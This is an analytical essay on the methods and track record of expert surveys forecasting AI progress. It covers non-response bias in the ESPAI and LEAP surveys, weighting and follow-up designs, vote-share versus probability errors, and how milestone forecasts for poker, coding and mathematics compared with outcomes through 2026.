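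Grace asked lilly where she got the impression that researchers are unconcerned, and why that source was less biased than the survey. The impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the earlier results did not match what friends and colleagues thought. Christiano's own impression of academic opinion agreed with the survey. Circles of friends are also samples, and nobody can measure their selection bias, so neither impression is strong evidence. Christiano thought a bigger problem than non-response was that most respondents had not thought seriously about the impacts of AI and were giving intuitive reactions.

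### How good the evidence is on extinction

Grace's 2025 reply in the AI Impacts FAQ makes a better case than the forum discussion did. She argues that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, many others should have quit when they reached those questions, but 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. She also considers how much it could matter that researchers recognize her name or group. Four respondents mentioned her by name in their written answers in 2024, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown.

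Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought (for example, "It has come up in conversation a few times") to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or a similar loss of human power was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People with so little interest are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey out of concern about AI, so concerned volunteers probably don't explain the 5%.

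(A table in the 2023 paper seems to show a much stronger link between thought and concern. It has 71% of respondents who had thought a lot giving more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. The next table in the same appendix puts the median answer of people who had thought more at 5%, and a group in which 71% answered above 10% cannot have a median of 5%. One of the tables must be wrong, and the second fits the paper's overall figures better.)

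The median answer of 5% on the question about extremely bad outcomes is less robust to non-response bias than it may appear. So many respondents chose exactly 5% that the median can stay the same while the rest of the distribution shifts. Even moderate selection could also lower it. On this question, 57.8% of respondents answered 5% or more. If they were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, fewer than half of all the invited researchers would hold that view, and the true median would be below 5%. Christiano thought a ratio of about 1.5 plausible, so bias could have raised the reported median. The broader finding that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk holds under much stronger selection.

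The sample may also understate concern in some respects. People with first degrees from Asia replied less often, and on the questions specifically about extinction their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for those with first degrees from Europe and North America.

### Why the evidence is weaker for dates

Some of Grace's arguments also apply to the HLMI forecasts. Few people skipped the date questions, so almost all the possible bias comes from people who never started the survey. The under-represented Asian group expects HLMI sooner, which also counts against the critics' argument.

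Her main precaution, the vague invitation, protects the extinction figures much better than the dates. Researchers worried about extinction had no special reason to open an email about "the future of AI progress", but those excited by rapid progress did, as did those who thought claims of rapid progress were nonsense and wanted to say so. The wording could therefore have selected people by their views on when HLMI will arrive, biasing the dates in either direction.

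The best check on the extinction estimates used the answers of people who had thought little about the subject, and nobody has published an equivalent for dates either. The remaining evidence on dates is one matched comparison of 49 people, three answers obtained by personal email, and demographic data that hardly predict views on HLMI. The measured differences imply that the reported date for HLMI is a year or two too late. The refusals that people have explained suggest the opposite, because Dreyfus dismissed the idea of imminent superintelligence and Dietterich objected to assuming that HLMI will exist. But skeptics may be more likely to explain a refusal than a busy engineer at an AI company who expects HLMI by 2030 and deletes the email unread.

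## Weighting, follow-up samples and fixed panels

Survey statisticians have several ways to correct for non-response, all of which require assumptions about the missing answers. Weighting, the cheapest, assumes that academics who ignored the survey think like academics who replied. With more expensive methods, researchers track down some of the people who didn't reply and ask them. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead recruits experts once and pays the same people to make forecasts every month.

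### Weighting by known traits

Weighting counts the replies of under-represented groups more heavily. Suppose a survey team invites 600 academics and 400 industry researchers. 40% of the academics and 60% of the industry researchers expect HLMI by 2047, which is 48% of everyone invited. 20% of the academics and 10% of the industry researchers reply.

| | Invited | Of whom expect HLMI by 2047 | Replies | Of which expect HLMI by 2047 |
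|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 600 | 240 | 120 | 48 |
| Industry | 400 | 240 | 40 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 480 | 160 | 72 |

Among the replies, 72 out of 160 expect HLMI by 2047, or 45%. To correct this, the team gives each reply a weight:

weight = group's share of the invitations / group's share of the replies

Academics made up 60% of the invitations and 75% of the replies, so each academic reply gets a weight of 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. Each industry reply gets a weight of 0.4/0.25, or 1.6. The weighted share is (48 × 0.8 + 24 × 1.6)/160 = 48%, which is the correct figure.

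The correction works here because, within each group, people who expected HLMI by 2047 were as likely to reply as people who didn't. Now suppose they were twice as likely to reply, with rates of 30% against 15% among academics and 15% against 7.5% in industry. The team receives 126 academic replies, 72 of them from people who expect HLMI by 2047, and 48 industry replies, 36 of them from people who do. The raw share is 62%, and weighting raises it to 64%, further from the true 48%. Weighting corrects the shortage of industry replies, which had offset part of the error, but it doesn't correct for the higher reply rate among people who expect HLMI by 2047.

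With W(g) for the share of group g among those invited, the bias that remains after weighting is approximately

Σ W(g) × Cov(π, Y within g) / (average of π within g), summed over the groups

This is the earlier formula for non-response bias, applied within each group. Weighting therefore helps most when the groups differ in both response and opinion, and when people within each group are similar. Region, employer and citations are poor variables for weighting ESPAI, because the differences survey teams have measured would move the HLMI date by about three years at most.

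Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), note that earlier teams had collected such facts about AI experts but had not used them to reweight the results. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers by raking, the standard method in public opinion polling. An analyst adjusts the weights until the sample's ages match those of the people on the invitation list, then does the same for gender, which slightly upsets the age match, and repeats the cycle until every trait is close to its target. The table shows some of the traits in LEAP's first survey.

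| | Invitation list | Repliers | Repliers after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Has ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

Ties to effective altruism probably predict opinions about AI much better than citations do. People with such ties were about 2.4 times as likely to be in the sample as people without them, well above the ratio of 1.5 that Christiano thought realistic for ESPAI. The definition is broad and covers anyone who works on AI safety or whose employer has had funding ties to the movement. It also covers people who say they are close to the movement, which LEAP could find out more easily for people who joined. Staff of the top labs were only about 40% as likely to be in the sample as other people.

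Murphy and colleagues found that weighting made no meaningful difference to their results. This is mildly reassuring about the two traits, but they also found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar forecasts, and weighting can't change an average much when the groups agree. It also can't show whether the economists who agreed to forecast AI every month think like those who refused.

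Unequal weights also reduce precision. The effective number of replies is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each reply's weight. If LEAP weighted only on effective altruism and lab employment, and the two were unrelated, the average from its 339 experts would be about as precise as one from 270 equally weighted experts.

### Late repliers and follow-up samples

A survey team can get a hint about non-repliers from people who answered only after a reminder, since they would otherwise have been non-repliers too. In ESPAI's 2022 round, about half of the respondents were in this group. If their forecasts differ from those of people who answered without a reminder, the forecasts of people who never answered may differ in the same direction.

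Suppose 8.5% of those invited reply at once and give HLMI an average 52% chance by 2047, and another 8.5% reply after reminders and give it an average of 48%. If everyone who never replied thinks like the late repliers, the average for the whole list is about 48%, compared with 50% among respondents. Comparing early and late replies takes almost no extra work because survey software records when each reply arrives. With 1,700 forecasts split evenly between the two groups, the comparison could detect a difference of about three percentage points.

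The weakness of comparing early and late replies is that it assumes people who never reply are like late repliers, only more so. Reminders work on people who were busy or forgot, but not on someone like Dreyfus, who refused on principle, so a survey could show no difference between early and late replies and still be badly biased.

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a method that replaces this assumption with data. A survey team mails a questionnaire to everyone on its list, then draws a random sample of the people who did not answer and sends interviewers to them. Suppose n₁ of the n people invited reply and n₂ do not. The estimate is

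(n₁/n) × (average of the repliers) + (n₂/n) × (average of the follow-up sample)

If 10% of researchers reply to the email and give HLMI an average 50% chance by 2047, and a random sample of the others gives it 42%, the estimate for all researchers is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 42, or 42.8%. Because the team picks this sample at random, it represents all the non-repliers, whatever their reasons for ignoring the email, so the method works even if the people who replied differ from those who didn't.

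Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the follow-up sample. If it contains m people whose answers have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is about (n₂/n) × σ/√m. With 300 people and a standard deviation of 34 points, as in ESPAI, this is 0.9 × 34/√300, or 1.8 points.

The table shows the method applied to a list of 20,000 researchers. The assumed costs are $50 for each reply to the email, the amount ESPAI paid, and $300 for each person in the follow-up, which covers a larger payment and the work of reaching them. The alternative design is to email only 800 researchers, chosen at random.

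| | Email all 20,000 | Email 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies at 10% | 2,000 | 80 |
| Non-repliers | 18,000 | 720 |
| Follow-up sample | 300 | 300 |
| Cost of replies | $100,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of follow-up | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Total cost | $190,000 | $94,000 |
| 95% margin of error | ±3.4 points | ±3.5 points |

The smaller survey is nearly as precise at half the price, because the extra 1,920 replies represent only a tenth of the researchers. A large number of replies is still useful for comparing subgroups or testing question wordings, but for estimating what the whole field thinks, the money is better spent on following up with people who didn't reply. On the 2023 HLMI curve, a margin of 3.5 points corresponds to about two or three years.

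These figures assume that all 300 people in the follow-up answer. If only 60% do, so the team has to contact 500 people to get 300 answers, the combined replies represent 10% + 0.9 × 60%, or 64% of the list. Manski's bounds, which assume nothing about the rest, then span 36 points instead of 90. The survey would also pass *JAMA*'s 60% test. If only about a tenth answer, as when Müller and Bostrom heard from three of their 28 non-repliers, the bounds barely narrow.

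Getting answers from 60% of busy researchers would be hard, and money alone may not be enough, since offering $100 instead of $50 did not seem to raise ESPAI's response rate. A team could phone people, ask colleagues to introduce them, or cut the questionnaire to the single question on HLMI. It would have to keep the original wording and give each framing to half of the sample, or it would confuse the effect of the question with the effect of non-response.

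### Randomly varied payments

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman studied a similar problem with wages. Researchers could observe wages only for women who had jobs, and those women might differ from women without jobs. He addressed this by modeling who gets into the data together with the quantity of interest.

For a survey, the model gives each person a hidden eagerness to reply, which follows a bell curve. If 10% reply, they are the most eager 10%. Write μ for the average answer of everyone invited, r for the response rate, and b for how much higher the average answer is among people one standard deviation more eager. Then

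average of repliers = μ + b × λ(r)

λ(r) is the average eagerness of the people who reply, in standard deviations above the mean. It is 1.75 when 10% reply and 1.16 when 30% do. One survey gives one equation with two unknowns, μ and b, but a team that gets different response rates from two comparable groups has two equations and can solve for both.

Suppose a team splits 20,000 researchers at random and offers $200 to one half and nothing to the other. Of those offered nothing, 10% reply, and they give an average chance of 54% that HLMI arrives by 2047. Of those offered $200, 30% reply, and their average is 50%. Solving the equations gives b = 6.7 and μ = 42%, so the true average would be lower than either group's average.

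The method requires a variable that affects whether people reply but is unrelated to their opinion. A randomly assigned payment qualifies, because people's views of HLMI don't affect which offer they get, and a $200 offer is unlikely to change those views. Seniority would not work, because senior researchers reply less often but may also think differently about AI, and the model could not separate the two. Without a suitable variable, the estimate depends entirely on the assumed bell curve, which nobody can check against people who did not answer.

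The choice of curve still matters when the payments are random, because the team has to extrapolate from a 30% response rate to a full response. If the average fell in a straight line as the response rate rose, the example would give 36% instead of 42%. The model also assumes that people differ in only one kind of eagerness to reply. Money may attract graduate students, while interest in the subject attracts people with strong views. Raising the payment would then change the mix of respondents instead of just adding less eager ones.

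The design is also expensive. In the example, the team would pay $600,000 to the 3,000 people in the paid half, and the margin of error on μ would be about 5.4 points, wider than in the $94,000 follow-up. ESPAI's 2023 pilot randomly offered payment to one of two groups of about 1,000 people, so in principle it could support such a correction. But if payment had raised the response rate from 10% to 15%, the margin of error would have been about 70 points.

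### A fixed panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. Murphy and colleagues say they wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They compiled lists of highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. When too few people joined, they added more names.

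| | Original list | Expanded list | Answered at least one survey | Share of expanded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The full panel had 339 experts after the first three surveys. Of these, 59 presumably joined mostly through recommendations, since invited experts suggested another 172 people. Murphy and colleagues included these recruits in the weighted results but did not use their data to set the weighting targets.

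A panel therefore moves non-response to the recruitment stage without removing it. LEAP's take-up was lower than ESPAI's 10% response rate in 2024, understandably, since ESPAI asked for 16 minutes and LEAP asked for monthly surveys over at least three years. Industry staff, whose views are the hardest to obtain elsewhere, were the least likely to join.

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. Most had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The Institute invited 67 superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting record rather than any knowledge of AI, and nearly 90% joined. About 1,400 members of the public also take part.

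Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey, and spend a median of 44 minutes on each. They write explanations of their forecasts, and the Institute pays prizes for accuracy. It scores forecasts with what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they actually believe. The Brier score, for example, penalizes a forecast of p by (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of

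0.3 × (p − 1)² + 0.7 × p²

which is smallest when p is 0.3. ESPAI pays the same amount whatever a respondent answers. But prizes can reward accuracy only on questions that resolve while the panel is running, so they offer little incentive on a question about 2050.

Panels also lose members. Expert completions fell by 23% between LEAP's first and second surveys, then by 4% between the second and third. If the people who leave hold different views, the panel's average changes even when nobody revises their forecast. For example, if a third of the members left, and they had given HLMI a chance 10 percentage points lower than those who stayed, the average would rise by 3.3 points.

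Comparing only people who answered both times avoids this false change. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey that asked panelists to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from 5 to 10. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

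Some individuals changed their forecasts by more than these small averages. Among the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. ESPAI, which draws fresh samples, could have shown only the net change. Sarma and colleagues suggest that following individuals may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

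The 264 people are two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who answered at least one of the first three surveys. Their opinions may have changed differently from those of people who left or researchers who never joined. Panel members also become less typical over time because, unlike most other researchers, they think about AI forecasts every month and can compare their answers with everyone else's.

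Sharing answers in this way resembles the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI between 2014 and 2024, and list experts dropping out as one of the method's traditional problems. Convergence within such a group is weak evidence that outside experts would agree, because the members have seen one another's answers.

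### What LEAP's 2050 date means

LEAP's eighth survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and the Institute published the results in June. The question used the panel's definition of AGI given earlier, under which AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks. It adds that the system must be commercially available and must reach this standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged against people's performance in 2025. (A footnote to the same results describes the milestone differently, as beating "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.)

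The widely reported median year, 2050, assumes that before 2100 more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. Panelists first estimated the probability of this, and the median expert said 80%. They then estimated when it would happen, assuming that it did, and the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

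An expert who gave all of these median answers would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

For the unconditional probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability would have to reach 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, which gives a date of about 2057. This date is comparable with ESPAI's 50% dates, which also include respondents' doubts about whether the event will ever happen. It is approximate because the experts with the median probability may not be the ones with the median year.

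Asking separately whether the event will happen improves on ESPAI, whose analysts fit curves that always climb to 100%. But the LEAP question is about what panelists will agree on rather than what machines can do. The median year is therefore later than the one they expect for AGI itself if experts are slow to admit that a threshold has passed, and earlier if experts are easily impressed.

### Vote shares reported as probabilities

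LEAP had already had trouble with this kind of question in its first survey. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match for reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Institute's paper reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario, and contrasted this with the much faster progress that heads of AI companies had predicted.

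A forecast of how many people will say something is not a probability that the thing will be true. The blogger titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, credits the forum user Yarrow Bouchard with noticing the problem and works through what it does to the numbers. Write p for someone's probability of rapid progress, a for the share of panelists they expect to say "rapid" if it happens, and c for the share they expect to say so if it does not. The vote share they should expect on average is

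p × a + (1 − p) × c

A forecaster might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect 90% of panelists to recognize it if it happens and 20% to report it if it doesn't. They should then forecast that 36% of panelists will report rapid progress (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20). This forecast equals their own probability only if they expect the panel to make no mistakes, or if the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

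The best answer also depends on the scoring. LEAP penalizes the square of the error, so the best answer is the average of the possible vote shares, 36%. If it penalized the size of the error instead, the best answer would be the more likely vote share, 20%. Titotal doubted that many respondents worked this out. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, said he had misread it. Some people may therefore have given their own probability, others the probability of a majority verdict, and others a vote share.

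The Institute's researchers defended the design on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. The researchers can count votes even then, but they can't score a forecast without an agreed outcome. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, also argued that it is useful to know what a stubborn expert thinks other experts will say. Titotal agreed that scoring has value, but pointed out that the answers mix a person's view of AI with their view of the panel. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel gives the same answer as someone who thinks the panel votes at random.

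The Institute corrected the wording, and the paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the original are still online, so the "23% chance" continues to circulate. Karger said the error had little effect on the report's five main findings because each rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted this. But the corrected figure does not measure how likely experts think rapid progress is. Titotal would ask for that probability directly and add a question about the panel's verdict for scoring.

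The AGI question in the eighth survey partly fixes the problem by asking for a probability instead of a vote share. Respondents are less likely to confuse the two, but the event they are forecasting is still a verdict by the panel.

A commenter on titotal's article separately objected that even the slow scenario described rapid progress. In that scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. The median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, was mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot, although its criteria were stricter. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario could only choose "slow", and reading that scenario first may have raised their idea of what counts as normal.

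### Forecasters who choose themselves

Metaculus has no invitation list and therefore no response rate. Its users choose which questions to answer, so its dates come only from people interested enough in the question to look for it. According to the same commenter, many users come from the effective altruist and LessWrong communities, where belief in near-term AGI is strong. Analysts can compare the share of such people among LEAP's experts with their share on the invitation list and correct for any difference, but they have no equivalent list for weighting Metaculus forecasts.

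The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, goes further in the same direction, with forecasts that represent only the people who make them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) reported that all six authors now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

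LEAP's experts expected AGI much later than the AI Futures forecasters did. Their median answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25). The definitions can't explain the difference, since automating all white-collar work is at least as demanding as LEAP's AGI. Timing may explain part of it, because LEAP's panelists answered in the spring and the AI Futures forecasters changed their dates after new evidence appeared in November.

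That evidence came from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. In August, even in the fastest version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

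They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing promising ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, but also requiring the runs to match an estimate for May gave a later date.

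The group's dates have moved both later and earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, gave a median of 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 that August, and December 2030 in January 2026 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*). By April 2026 his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. These milestones differ, so the dates do not form a single series.

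Small groups like this can publish their reasoning in full and revise it within days. But six people who discuss the same evidence do not provide six independent forecasts. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their average is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For six forecasters and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2.

The same problem affects forecasters outside the group who changed their forecasts because of the METR report. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in that report. Mother Jones also describes the people most worried about AI takeover as a small world. Later in November, OpenAI published a report with richer data, which found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress on a similar measure. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier after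 the METR report, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thought many people were reacting late to things Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

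## How the forecasts have fared

Even a survey that every AI researcher answered could give the wrong date, and only events can show whether it did. HLMI has not arrived, so the forecasts have to be tested on the narrower tasks that ESPAI asks about. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the 2016 survey, notes that many of its tasks were forecast to be feasible within a decade, and that the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were. Respondents gave 20 of the 32 tasks an even chance or better of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

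### Ten tasks and their outcomes

The table compares forecasts for ten tasks with what AI had done by December 2026. Scott Alexander's blog post *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the median answers from 2016 and 2022. The pooled dates come from averaging respondents' curves, as for HLMI. For 2023, Grace and colleagues stated only a few of the pooled dates and plotted the rest on a chart, so "by 2033" means only that AI was forecast to have at least an even chance of doing the task within ten years.

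| Task | 2016, median | 2016, pooled | 2022, median | 2023, pooled | Has AI done it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2020 | 2027 | by 2033 | Yes, in 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | by 2033 | Yes, in 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | by 2033 | Yes, by 2023 |
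| Fold laundry as well as a clothing-store employee | 2021–22 | 2022 | 2027 | by 2033 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 | by 2033 | Not by 2023 |
| Fine-tune a language model from a one-sentence request | – | – | – | by 2028 | Probably, by late 2025 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2050 | 2027 | by 2033 | Almost certainly, by September 2026 |
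| Routinely find and prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | Proving them, yes; choosing them, unclear |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | – | – | – | 2050 | Yes, in September 2026 |
| Write a novel good enough for the bestseller list | 2046 | 2049 | 2032 | before 2030 | No agreed verdict |

Alexander graded the 2016 list in 2023 with the help of three judges, and the first five outcomes are theirs. By his count, the 2016 respondents dated six tasks too early and six too late, but by the dates in his own table, seven or eight were too early, depending on whether a miss of half a year counts. Some of the respondents' apparent accuracy depends on which average one uses. Alexander was astonished that they had predicted that AI would write history essays in 2023, but the 2016 team's published pooled date was 2026. Only 42 people answered the question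 about essays, 31 the one about theorems and 27 the one about a novel, so chance could move any of these dates by years.

By 2023, AI had not mastered laundry or Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, although the 2016 respondents had expected it to master both by then. Respondents in both 2016 and 2022 expected AI to master Angry Birds before any other task in the survey.

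ESPAI counts a task as feasible when a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so a task that no machine has done may still be feasible. Few laboratories have a reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, for example. Similarly, a task that AI first did in September 2026 may have been feasible since late 2025. Grading by first demonstration therefore tends to date feasibility too late.

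The evidence on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, is indirect. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which human experts score 1. One of the problems is to fine-tune the language model GPT-2, but RE-Bench supplies starting code and ESPAI's version of the task does not.

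### Mathematics

The forecasts for mathematics missed by much more, and in the other direction. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The 2023 respondents had given AI a 50% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem within 27 years, and it took three. ESPAI's December 2024 round, held less than two years before the event, gave an even later date of about 2054.

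The Putnam result is inferred from harder tests. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, problems in the FrontierMath benchmark typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. Todd reports that AI solved 94% of them by September 2026. Unlike FrontierMath, which checks only final answers, the Putnam competition requires written proofs, but a system that can prove open conjectures can presumably write proofs for students' problems.

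The forecast for publishable theorems is harder to judge because the ESPAI task requires a machine to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with them. People had posed the famous problems that AI solved in 2026, so the solutions show that machines can prove theorems but not that they can choose which ones are worth proving.

The bestseller forecast has no clear outcome for a different reason. Sales depend on a book's publisher, marketing and author's name as well as its writing, so a novel can be good enough for the list without reaching it. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write such a novel before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. They expected it to take at least 15 years longer to prove publishable theorems and at least 20 years longer to solve the unsolved problem. AI solved the problem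 while people could still dispute whether it had written a good enough novel.

### Dates that move with the calendar

Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, although they had seen more progress and so should have forecast better. In Alexander's longer list, 27 of 32 tasks moved later between 2016 and 2022. The median shift was three years, halfway between the zero expected if respondents had kept naming the same year and the six expected if they had kept naming the same distance from the present.

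Alexander connects this with "Platt's Law", a version of the pattern that Müller and Bostrom noticed, in which transformative AI is always about 30 years away instead of 25. Respondents without a detailed model of a problem may choose a wait that sounds right for something difficult but possible, and give the same answer whenever they are asked. A seven-year forecast made this way in 2016 looked accurate when AI arrived in 2023, while a similar forecast made in 2022 looked much too long.

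The 2022 respondents also gave future dates for things that AI had already done. They expected a poker victory in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that they had misunderstood such questions, since surveys rarely ask for forecasts of past events. But that would not explain their forecasts for five other tasks on the list, which they expected to take between four and ten years. The judges ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, had done all five.

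Alexander concludes that the 2022 round did far worse than the 2016 one, because AI achieved nine tasks earlier than the median forecast and none later. But he was writing in 2023, and the earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024, so no task could have been late yet. His stronger evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. Well-calibrated forecasters should expect about three such misses in 32 tasks. However, ChatGPT alone accounts for several of the eight, so they were not separate misses.

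Respondents were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would master first. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance.

ChatGPT changed expectations for some tasks more than others. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who gave their forecasts in years. After trimming extreme answers, they found that the average expected wait for AI to write a bestselling novel had fallen by six years (95% interval 2.4 to 9.7). The expected wait for AI to prove publishable theorems had not changed, though the margin of error was about seven years either way. ChatGPT's fluent prose seems to have persuaded researchers that machines would soon write novels, but not that mathematics was close.

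### Forecasts for 2025

In a more recent test, the website AI Digest asked people around the end of 2024 to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI scored the 421 forecasts. The questions covered several benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests the repair of real software, Cybench uses problems from hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests everyday computer use.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
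|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

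The benchmark forecasts were good, and the worst of them, for Cybench, was 20 points too low. Forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were poor. Forecasters expected about half the revenue that the companies achieved and three times the public concern that arose. OpenAI's rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons rose from "medium" to "high", which forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

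An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The $4.7 billion total included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still well short of the actual result, which was 4.8 times the correct figure.

The FrontierMath result is less impressive than it looks in the table. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the model's score of 24% was already higher than earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later participants knew the score and forecast much higher, so some of the accuracy came from answering late.

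AI Digest recruited these forecasters mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample of any group. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Half of all participants expected HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 38% gave such an outcome a chance of at least 10%.

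Open forecasting sites have a mixed record on AI. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

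Todd compared a wider range of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly all had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though slightly. Todd suggests that someone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

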